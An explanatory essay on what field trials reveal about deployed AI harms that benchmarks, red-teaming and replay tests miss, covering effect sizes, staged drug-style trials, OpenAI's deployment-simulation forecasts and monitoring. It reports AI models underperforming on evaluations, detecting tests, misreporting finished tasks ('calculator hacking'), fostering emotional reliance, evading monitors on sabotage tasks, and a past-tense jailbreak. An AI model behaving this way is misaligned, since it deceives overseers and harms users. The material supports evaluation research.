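# What field trials reveal about deployed AI harms that pre-deployment evaluation misses

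## What tests before release measure and what field trials measure

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually test them before release. They give a system exam questions, pay people to provoke it into harmful answers, and sometimes watch volunteers work with it for an afternoon. Pre-deployment evaluation is any test of an AI system before its intended users have it. A field trial takes place where people will use the system, such as a school, clinic, office or home. Researchers compare people who have the system with people who do not, and preferably assign them to the two groups at random.

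Suppose the developer of an algebra tutor chatbot asks it 1,000 questions and it answers 950 correctly. This test measures the chatbot's accuracy. A university then gives the chatbot to half of its algebra classes for a term and compares their exam grades with those of the classes that didn't get it. This trial measures the effect on students, whether they ignored the chatbot, used it to understand a proof, or copied its answers into their homework. A tutor that is right 95% of the time can still lower a class's grades if students stop doing the exercises themselves, and the developer can't tell from the accuracy test whether they will.

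### Five kinds of evaluation

The main methods differ in what the researchers leave to chance, whom they involve, what they record and how long they go on.

| Method | What chance decides | Who takes part | What researchers record | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Nothing | No users; software or graders score the model's answers | Share of a fixed set of tasks that the model gets right | Hours to days |
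| Red-teaming | Nothing | Experts, contractors or other AI systems in the role of attacker | Harmful or forbidden behaviour that they manage to provoke | Days to weeks |
| Human uplift study | Who works with AI and who without | Volunteers, often students or professionals | Their performance on a set task | One session to several weeks |
| A/B test | Which version of a product each user sees | Existing users, often unaware of the test | Clicks, ratings, time spent, return visits | Days to weeks |
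| Field trial | Which people, classes or clinics get the system | Its intended users, in their usual setting | Results that matter to them, such as grades or health | A term to several years |

Benchmarks are attractive because a developer can run the same tasks on every new model and compare the scores. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts the rules of medical and social-science experiments to AI, warns against taking a high score as a sign that the model's users will do better at their own work.

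Red-teaming is more interactive. Testers act as adversaries, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon, and change tactics as they learn what works. They look for the worst behaviour the system will produce. They cannot estimate how often ordinary users encounter that behaviour or how it affects them, because the exercise includes no ordinary users and no comparison group.

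In a human uplift study, researchers give some participants access to AI, withhold it from a comparison group and measure how well both perform. Some of these studies test whether a chatbot would help an attacker make a biological weapon. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised controlled trials (experiments in which chance decides who gets the treatment). The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000; the median was 110. Most teams recruited people they could easily reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. Paskov and colleagues concede that "uplift" is a misnomer, because access to AI does not always improve performance.

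*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) is an example of a short, supervised study. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay in proctored sessions, some with ordinary AI tools and some without. Those with AI scored higher on an unaided knowledge test straight afterwards, and the gain was still there a week later. This is good evidence about one supervised sitting, but it doesn't show whether students who have the same tools at home all year learn more.

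Technology companies routinely run A/B tests, in which they show one version of a product to a random share of users and another version to the rest, then compare what the users do. The users and the setting are real, but a company can only measure what it can observe. Its logs show which version of an AI tutor brings more pupils back the next day, but not the pupils' exam results. And because the test compares two versions, it can't detect a harm that both cause equally.

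Field trials measure outcomes such as exam results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools instructors had designed for their own classes improved learning in a trial of 7,200 students over three semesters. This result may not hold for other tools. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two AI tutors, one that may have helped struggling middle-school pupils with mathematics and another that hurt college students' grades. The methods also overlap, because an uplift study that runs for a term in working classrooms is a field trial even if its organisers don't call it one.

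### How to read the result of a trial

A study that did not assign students at random shows why random assignment matters. Rojas's *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* describes two back-to-back sections of an economics course with the same teacher, syllabus and exams. The morning section was not allowed to use AI, while the afternoon section could use it, with training and a requirement to disclose its use. The students with AI did no better on supervised exams or in their final grades. According to UMass Amherst, where the study took place, Rojas chose the afternoon section for AI because afternoon sections have tended to do slightly worse, so a gain would have been more convincing. That choice also makes the absence of a gain hard to interpret, because AI may have had no effect or may have raised a weaker class to the level of a stronger one.

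Random assignment addresses this doubt. If a coin toss decides whether each of 1,000 students gets the system, strong and weak students will each be split about evenly between the two groups. Researchers can then attribute any difference in grades larger than chance would produce to the system.

They usually report the difference as an effect size, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the scores spread. If exam scores have an SD of 10 points and the tutored group averages two points more, the effect size is 0.2 SD. Education programmes tend to have much smaller effects. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis reanalysed 141 large trials with 1.2 million children and found an average of 0.06 SD, or 0.6 points on the same exam. Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes* converts that average into a probability: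 a random member of the treated group outscores a random member of the comparison group 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if the programme had no effect. (For scores that follow a bell curve, the probability is Φ(d/√2), where d is the effect size and Φ the cumulative normal distribution.) In the supervised essay experiment, the gain on the immediate test was 0.27 SD, which gives a probability of about 57.6%. A harm of 0.06 SD would be as hard to see as a benefit of that size, and no teacher would notice it in a class of 30.

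Many people who get a system never use it, and the share who do is called take-up. Palmer (2026) reported in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that take-up was 15% among students in a trial of a study assistant, which the University of Maryland ran before any campus-wide release. The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of the offer on users and non-users together. Suppose that a tutor raises each user's score by 0.4 SD and does nothing for anyone else. With take-up of 15%, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 SD. A school deciding whether to buy the tutor for everyone needs the 0.06 figure, while a pupil deciding whether to use it would rather know the 0.4. Researchers can recover the effect on users by dividing the intent-to-treat effect by take-up, provided that the offer makes no difference to those who ignore it. Comparing users directly with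 the comparison group would be misleading, because keen students are more likely to be users.

Pupils in one class also share a teacher and talk to each other, so a pupil without the chatbot can borrow a neighbour's. When one person's use affects others in this way, the effect is called a spillover. To limit spillovers, researchers often use cluster randomisation, which assigns whole groups, for example by giving the chatbot to 20 of 40 classes. This makes the results less precise, because classmates resemble each other and each additional one adds less information. If each class has m pupils and a share ρ of the variation in scores lies between classes, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 40 classes of 25 pupils and a ρ of 0.15, the factor is 4.6, so the trial of 1,000 pupils is about as informative as one with 217 pupils assigned individually. Two classes,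 as in the economics course, are too few even if researchers assign them at random.

A small trial that finds no harm may be weak evidence of safety, because it may have low statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. For a study with 30 people in each group and a true effect of 0.4 SD, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts the power below 20% at the strict 0.5% false-alarm rate it recommends for new claims. At the customary 5% rate, the power is about a third. At that same 5% rate, an uplift study of median size, with 110 people in two equal groups, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.53 SD or more. To detect an effect of 0.06 SD with the same reliability, researchers need roughly 4,400 people in each group, and more if they assign whole classes rather than individual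 students.

### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel.

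The tests themselves are part of the problem. A model can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, and developers may have trained it on the same questions that testers later use. In experiments, models have also performed worse on evaluations than in other contexts, and it has become more common for them to distinguish a test from real use. Testers also cannot foresee every way a system will fail. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request may comply when the user rephrases it in the past tense. Bengio and colleagues caution that the risk is not necessarily low when a red team finds nothing.

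Even a sound benchmark may predict real behaviour badly, and Bengio and colleagues give two examples. In the first, researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Bengio and colleagues take this to imply that some harms surface only after release. But the researchers found these errors by asking the models other questions, so a better test could have caught them too. The second example, from medicine, is stronger evidence. Models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. This supports monitoring systems in use, but without a comparison group it cannot show whether patients were better or worse off than they would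 have been without the model.

The report lists field-testing as one way to analyse risk, complementing model evaluation, and makes no policy recommendations. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus across countries that the evaluation gap must be closed promptly.

### Four ways to miss a harm

A test can miss a harm because users behave differently from testers. A tester asks a complete question and reads the whole answer, but a student with a deadline may paste in the assignment and copy the answer, which is easy to do at home with no invigilator watching.

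Testers may also measure the wrong thing. They often rely on a proxy outcome, which is easier to record than what matters, such as user ratings in place of wellbeing. The economics students with AI reported higher efficiency and more confidence, but their grades were no better. Bengio and colleagues cite a trial of early-2025 AI tools in which experienced programmers believed that AI was making them faster, although it slowed them by 19% on complex tasks. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues point to a "learning penalty" in earlier studies: students did better on a task while they had AI and worse afterwards on their own, so a test that ended while they still had AI would record only the improvement.

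An average effect can hide harm to a minority. If four fifths of pupils gain 0.1 SD from a tutor and the remaining fifth lose 0.4 SD, the average effect is zero. Researchers call such differences between people or settings heterogeneous effects. The education think tank FutureEd reported on a randomised trial that gave teachers an AI assistant, after which their students felt less motivated to learn. The drop in motivation was largest among students whose teachers were already weaker, and those students also scored lower on their final exams.

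Finally, some harms show up only among many users or over a long time. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has less than a 10% chance of including even one case, while a product with 100 million users will have about 10,000 cases. Slow changes are just as easy to miss. FutureEd also described *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper on a shift in how students handle problems that are easy to hand to AI. The shift disappeared when students were supervised and grew steadily over nearly three years. AI is the most likely explanation, though the pattern alone does not prove it. A one-term trial early in that period would have caught little of the shift.

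A field trial is a good remedy for unrealistic use and, if its organisers choose the outcome well, for misleading measures. It reveals harm to a minority only if it has enough participants to compare groups, and like a laboratory study, it can miss rare or slow harms. It also takes time, and the developer may replace the system before the trial ends. One response is to require a staged field trial, a series of increasingly large trials in which a system must pass each one before more people get it, much as a new drug goes through successive phases. Another is to improve the tests, release systems gradually and rely on post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting evidence about their behaviour and effects after release. The dispute is over when and for which systems a trial should come before wide release.

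## The case for requiring staged field trials

In November 2025, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee met to discuss chatbots that provide psychotherapy. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, warned of outcomes "ranging from agony to recovery" (*Testimony to FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). Public Citizen urged the FDA to require "at least two well-designed randomized controlled clinical trials" of each chatbot before it goes on sale, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (2026). The trials might compare the chatbot with a licensed therapist or drug treatment.

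The principle behind this demand comes from medicine. A company that wants to sell a treatment must first show, in people and against a comparison group, that it does more good than harm. Until then, the treatment stays in trials. On this view, a chatbot that gives sensible answers to testers is at about the same stage as a drug that works in a test tube.

### How a drug reaches patients

Drug developers first test a drug in cell cultures and animals to learn what it does in a living organism and whether it is too toxic to give to a person. This stage takes 2 to 6.5 years, according to MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*. Before the first human trial, the developer sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and study plan. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, explains that reviewers then have 30 days to respond. They can impose a "clinical hold",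 which delays or stops the trial, for reasons such as unreasonable risk to participants.

In phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, to find out how much the body tolerates and what the acute side effects are. This takes several months. Phase 2 lasts up to two years and includes up to several hundred patients with the disease. It yields more safety data, but the groups are too small to show whether the drug helps. Researchers test that in phase 3, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. The developer needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before it can apply for approval. After approval, researchers follow several thousand patients in phase 4 to monitor safety.

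Drug trials enroll more people at each phase because small early trials limit how many people a bad drug can hurt, while larger later ones can reveal rarer harms. A side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once among 80 volunteers. If 1,500 patients take the drug in a phase 3 trial, the chance is 78%. Even a trial of that size will probably miss a harm that affects one in 10,000, so surveillance continues after approval.

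By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs move from phase 1 to phase 2, 33% from phase 2 to phase 3, and 25–30% beyond phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. Companies drop some of the others for commercial reasons, not because they are ineffective or unsafe. But all 100 had done well enough in the laboratory to be tried on people, and advocates of field trials see no reason to expect laboratory results to predict real-world performance any better for AI.

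### The same stages for an AI system

Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, matched the phases of drug development to AI tools in healthcare. Work on the algorithm and its data replaces chemistry and animal tests. Usability tests follow, then trials of the tool by its intended users, then a randomised trial of its effect on patients' health, and finally surveillance. Park and colleagues also note that a drug acts on the body directly, while an AI tool usually acts through the person who reads its output. The trial should therefore compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't, rather than compare the tool with clinicians.

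The sequence below has six stages, each ending with a gate. The example is a system that sorts patients' messages so that doctors see the most urgent first.

| Stage | What happens | What would stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Developers run it on old messages whose outcomes they know | It misses more emergencies than the nurses who sort messages now |
| Shadow deployment | It ranks live messages, but staff never see the ranking | Accuracy falls on live messages, or is much lower for one group of patients |
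| Small supervised pilot | One clinic uses it and a nurse checks every ranking | Nurses stop checking, or checking takes longer than sorting by hand |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which of 40 clinics use it | Urgent patients wait longer than in the other clinics, or the trial is too small to rule this out |
| Expanded trial | Several hundred clinics take part, some of them short of staff, without special help from the developer | The benefit disappears, or some patients do worse |
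| Monitored release | Any clinic can use it, and staff report incidents | Serious incidents exceed a set limit, or accuracy declines |

A gate is of little use if the organisers choose its limit after seeing the results. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, want researchers to publicly register the sample size, outcomes and method of analysis before collecting any data. They also caution that a pilot can show whether staff are able to use a system and what gets in their way, but is a poor basis for claims about effectiveness.

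Shadow deployment, which medical researchers often call a silent trial, is the least familiar of the six stages. The system receives real cases as they arrive, and researchers compare its predictions with what later happens to the patients. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. Its developers measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random infant with the obstruction than to a random infant without it. The AUC was 0.90 on the original data but fell to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance, though no infant's treatment depended on this faulty version. The infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format all differed from the original data. After the team corrected for these changes, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets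 of patients.

For the same reason, a silent trial cannot show whether patients benefit. It also suits prediction better than conversation. A chatbot in a silent trial can draft a reply to a patient's first message, but the patient will answer the human's reply instead, so the trial cannot show how a conversation with the chatbot would have continued. Even for prediction, hospitals have no settled method. A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found huge variation in how researchers run silent trials and what they measure.

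### Why the trial should come before release

The first argument for trials is that nobody can tell how a model affects people from its output alone. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-order effects, such as the accuracy of an algebra tutor's answers, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of using the system, such as its students' grades. Developers have often ignored second-order effects. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system. That figure is now three years old, and laboratory studies with users could fill some of the gap without a field trial.

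A comparison group is also hard to recover once everyone has the system. For example, a college's algebra pass rate might rise from 60% to 62% to 64% in successive years, then reach 65% the year after the college gives all its students a chatbot. The chatbot seems to have raised the rate by a point, but if the rate would otherwise have reached 66%, the chatbot lowered it by a point. Wilder and Zhou use a similar hypothetical to show how a simple before-and-after comparison can make a harm look like a success. Statisticians can extrapolate the old trend, but they have to assume that nothing else changed. A staged trial avoids that assumption. In a stepped-wedge trial, one of the designs Park and colleagues list, every site eventually gets the system, and the sites still waiting serve as the comparison group.

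Then there is the matter of who gains and who pays. Psychiatric Times' *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe* (2026), a commentary, accuses OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT without adequate safety tests. The company gained a dominant market share and a valuation of more than $500 billion, while the harm fell on patients. The commentary calls for stress tests, which are cheaper than trials, but its point about incentives applies to both. A developer that waits for a trial may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the result may be unwelcome. If the law makes every competitor wait, caution no longer costs any of them its place in the market. Lawsuits return some of the cost to developers, though only after the harm and only if the victim can prove its cause. Incentives can also distort the trial itself, and Park and colleagues conclude that developers ideally should not evaluate their own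 tools. (All six of them worked for IBM.)

Finally, some harms, such as a lost school year or a death, cannot be undone by withdrawing the chatbot. Worst Pills, Best Pills cites a study in which researchers sent chatbots 1,000 messages from imagined people in crisis, and more than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky. This is a good reason to test before release, but it is weaker support for field trials, since the researchers found the bad replies without one. A trial could also show whether people who have no therapist do better with an imperfect chatbot than with nothing, and it would confine the danger to a limited number of people who had agreed to take part.

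### More field evidence or a legal requirement

Many people who accept these arguments call for research and institutions rather than a law. Weidinger and colleagues, who come from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, draw three lessons from drugs, cars and aircraft: evaluators should measure performance in the real world, keep refining their measures, and build institutions that can pay for the work. They cite the staged testing of drugs as a model, and would start with high-risk fields such as medicine, law, education and finance. They also want monitoring after release, because some side effects are nearly impossible to anticipate. For example, reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination led to a warning and adjusted dosing for males aged 12 to 17.

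They don't propose a legal duty to run trials, although the history of car safety they recount could support one. The United States passed a vehicle safety act in 1966, and the campaigner Ralph Nader credited much of the later fall in deaths to enforcement of government standards.

*Reality Check* recommends what Schwartz and colleagues call field testing. Hundreds or thousands of people use an AI system in several sessions over days or weeks, with random assignment, while researchers record participants' behaviour and the system's output. Independent testing hubs, with experts from universities, industry and civil society, would organise the tests. But participants use the system in a simulated environment, so the method is closer to a long laboratory study than to a trial in a working school or clinic.

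*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes an attempt under way at Virginia State University to build such a hub, called the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME). In its "testing sandbox", large panels of remote participants do realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report when they corrected the output, worked around it or gave up. Researchers run scripted chatbot sessions through the same tasks to see where human use departs from the ideal. A "metrics hub" turns the records into indicators, such as how much work people had to redo, for organisations deciding whether to adopt a system.

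FRAME uses proxy tasks instead of dangerous ones, which protects participants but limits what it can find. A panel may show that people accept wrong medical advice, but not how many patients fall ill as a result. Schwartz and Waters compare today's laboratory-style AI tests to clinical trials, and argue that the missing layer is closer to epidemiology, the study of health across whole populations. The comparison to clinical trials is too generous, because researchers in a phase 3 trial measure what happens to patients, and few AI developers do anything similar.

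Those who want the law to require trials are more specific. *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee* rejects the 510(k) approval route for AI mental health devices because it relies on similarity to a product already on the market, and no such product exists. It says two stricter routes could be appropriate, "but only if they require randomized controlled trials". Many companies that now use those routes test their device on a single group of patients. This is a serious weakness for depression, which tends to come and go without treatment. If people sign up for a chatbot when they feel worst, many will feel better a month later even if the chatbot didn't help.

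Zuckerman and Public Citizen are asking for little more than the FDA already expects of comparable products. According to Law360, FDA official Pamela Scott told the same committee that the agency typically relies on double-blind randomised trials for digital mental health treatments without AI. Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project on clinical AI trials, instead told the eye-care magazine mivision that silent trials should become "a mandatory part of the process of adopting AI tools in medicine". All three demands cover only AI used in medicine.

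### Can one trial cover a system with many uses?

An obvious objection is that a developer could never finish running trials of every use of a chatbot. A drug treats a few conditions, while the same chatbot can write a poem, teach algebra and talk to someone who is thinking of suicide. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that developers often make generative AI open-ended on purpose, and that nobody can assess every use.

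Advocates can reply that regulators approve a drug only for particular conditions, and a doctor who prescribes it for something else goes beyond the evidence. The law could likewise require a trial for each high-stakes use of an AI system and exempt other uses. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this distinction between two medical tools. INTERNIST-1, an early diagnostic program, did not need a randomised trial because it replaced a doctor's own literature search. A triage system that decides which X-rays a professional will look at does need one, because a mistake could keep a patient from getting care.

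A trial of one use would not justify other uses. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a successful trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports only the tested combination of model, clinicians and working routine, and that any wider use needs more evidence. Gathering that evidence becomes onerous if the model keeps changing, so *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes trials in which a system continues to learn while researchers monitor it.

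The reply works well when a hospital or school chooses the use, and less well when users choose it themselves. Worst Pills, Best Pills repeats an estimate that more than 800 million people used AI chatbots each week in December 2025, about 64 million of them for help with relationships, health or other personal matters. Yet the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) records that the chairperson of the FDA meeting, Ami Bhatt, made clear that the committee would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. A rule tied to what a company advertises would apply to a therapy chatbot but not to the general chatbot that many of the same patients already use. Regulators could instead require a trial once enough people use a general system for therapy, but by then it would already be in wide release, and a comparison group would be hard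 to find.

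## The case for better tests, gradual release and monitoring instead

No developer can run a trial of every use of a general chatbot, but a developer often has a record of those uses in conversations with its previous model. OpenAI now replays such conversations with a new model before release. Other alternatives to requiring a trial are to release a system gradually and monitor it, or to run many short cycles of testing and revision instead of one long trial. Supporters of all three approaches accept that benchmarks miss harms, but they think there are quicker ways to find them than a long trial.

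### Replaying real conversations

Like red-teaming, most safety tests give little idea of how often a model will misbehave with ordinary users, because developers write or pick the prompts for their difficulty. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the alternative that OpenAI announced in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model, after removing names and account details. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.
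2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, and another AI model applies it to every reply. The share of replies that this grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of real conversations, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

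Suppose a user asked the old model three questions about a rash and then wrote, "So should I see a doctor?" The new model receives the whole exchange and answers the last question. If the grader finds invented facts in 120 of 100,000 such replies, the researchers predict the same rate after release.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. A developer can repeat the exercise for every new model, and it covers topics such as poems, algebra and medical worries in the proportions in which people raise them. It also produces a prediction that can be checked after release and found wrong. In their summary of the paper, the researchers recommend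 treating safety tests as "forecasts with post-release scorecards".

The forecasts were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Across three releases, there were also 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, while OpenAI's existing benchmark of difficult prompts did so in seven.

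A forecast that the new model will behave just like the old one is harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replay came closer than that forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The score was −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N, where p is here the forecast rate and the grader flagged K of N real replies. Lower scores are better, because the score rises as the forecast makes the actual count less likely. The replay was closer on eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those kinds matter most for a decision to release, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which ones they will be.

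Some errors were large. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Replies that fostered emotional reliance on the chatbot occurred 12.6 times per 100,000 with the previous model. The replay predicted a slight fall to 10.6, but the rate rose to 32.1. The score of 12 out of 13 excludes this category because the benchmark of difficult prompts doesn't cover it. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the replay and the live product, which engineers can reduce. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live product, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

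The team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the method and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results rest on the second set, which was blind to the outcomes. But a company deciding whether to release the model would have had only the first set, whose advantage over the difficult prompts could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

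Replay makes it harder for models to tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of items in ordinary evaluations. Newer models may be harder to fool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 tasks that employees had given to a coding agent. A second AI model imitated the files and tools, because an unreleased agent with access to live systems could do real damage. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of Astra's runs, compared with 0.135% for its predecessor. However, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra still did better than its predecessor on tasks where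 neither model voiced suspicion, so the comparison probably holds, but Astra's absolute rates are less reliable.

### What a replay leaves out

OpenAI does not expect the replay method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that answers a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times daily. For this reason OpenAI calls the replay "a complement to, not a replacement for" red-teaming and other targeted tests.

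The sampled conversations also come from people using the old model. If the new model can book flights or run a business's accounts, people will ask it to, but the old conversations don't contain those requests. As in a silent trial, the user never responds to the new model. Williams and colleagues report that adding further turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments, but they were forecasting what the model writes.

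Like an accuracy test, a replay records the model's output but not its effect on people. The check after release has the same limit because it applies the same grader to more conversations. OpenAI could therefore predict every rate perfectly while the grades of students using its models fell.

Independent researchers can run a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 of these conversations, and their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most tied to tools and long tasks, so an outside auditor would know least about the most autonomous systems.

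### Gradual release, from GPT-2 to GPT-6

If nobody can foresee how people will use a system, a developer can let some of them use it and learn from what happens. OpenAI made an early attempt at this with GPT-2, a language model announced in February 2019 that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI feared malicious uses, so it published only a small version. In May, OpenAI began to call its policy a "staged release", in which larger versions would follow, according to MIT Technology Review. The August version had 774 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), about half as many as the full model, VentureBeat reported. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) examined the policy for OpenAI.

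The delay gave others time to study the model, and OpenAI's research partners at Cornell University found that synthetic text could convince readers. But the delay didn't keep the technology from others. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2. When OpenAI released the full version in November, larger models had already appeared elsewhere. It kept to its plan because it wanted to offer others a "test case of a full staged release process".

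OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but each stage introduced a bigger model, whereas a staged field trial would give the same model to more people. OpenAI also could not take GPT-2 back from anyone who had downloaded it. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so the company can change it for everyone within days, as it did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made the chatbot flatter its users. A school that adopts a bad curriculum may be stuck with it for years, while a hosted chatbot's update is easy to withdraw, which is a strong argument for gradual release.

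By 2025 OpenAI was calling its approach "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, learning from how people use it and adjusting its safety measures (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI argued that AI would advance continuously rather than in one sudden leap, so lessons from today's models would carry over to tomorrow's. It attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the older belief in a leap. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, disagreed, saying that GPT-2 was already an example of iterative deployment because the company had released it in increments and shared lessons at each step. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because he thought OpenAI was moving towards a policy of continuing to release models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent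 danger.

The two positions conflict most directly over that burden. A trial requirement places it on the developer, while iterative deployment releases the system first and the evidence comes later. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers have dealt with it. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made the narrower point that the approach works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time.

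GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own scale. This means that, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI made the model pass an alignment test before employees could use it, limited its internal deployment at first, and monitored all its work with tools. The monitor alerts people who can stop a task. OpenAI later extended similar monitoring to outside customers and restricted some abilities to users with special access. OpenAI notes that Astra's results on a hacking benchmark came from a setting called Daybreak Blue, not the default product.

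These steps are much stricter than those for GPT-2, and they show that a developer can release a model without giving everyone full access at once. But they mainly catch misuse of the model and misbehaviour by it, not harm to users' learning or health.

### What to monitor after release

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough inventory of monitoring problems. It was produced by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, and draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report sorts monitoring into six categories.

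| Category | What monitors want to know | A problem nobody has solved |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to compare it with are often late, costly or missing |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Records are scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its outputs good? | Developers know little about who the users are or how use changes them |
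| Security | Can attackers break or misuse it? | A model may behave well only while someone is monitoring it |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Many organisations don't check for violations of their own terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | A harm may be spread over thousands of people and invisible in each of them |

The harms that most concern advocates of field trials fall under human factors and large-scale impacts, which are hard to monitor. Developers could ask users how they are doing, but a workshop participant pointed out that most people ignore pop-up surveys or answer only when they are unhappy. Another said that a system's risks depend on whether its users are children, doctors or people in care, which the developer may not know. Deception by models is also a growing problem. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade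 the company's monitors on sabotage tasks when instructed to do so.

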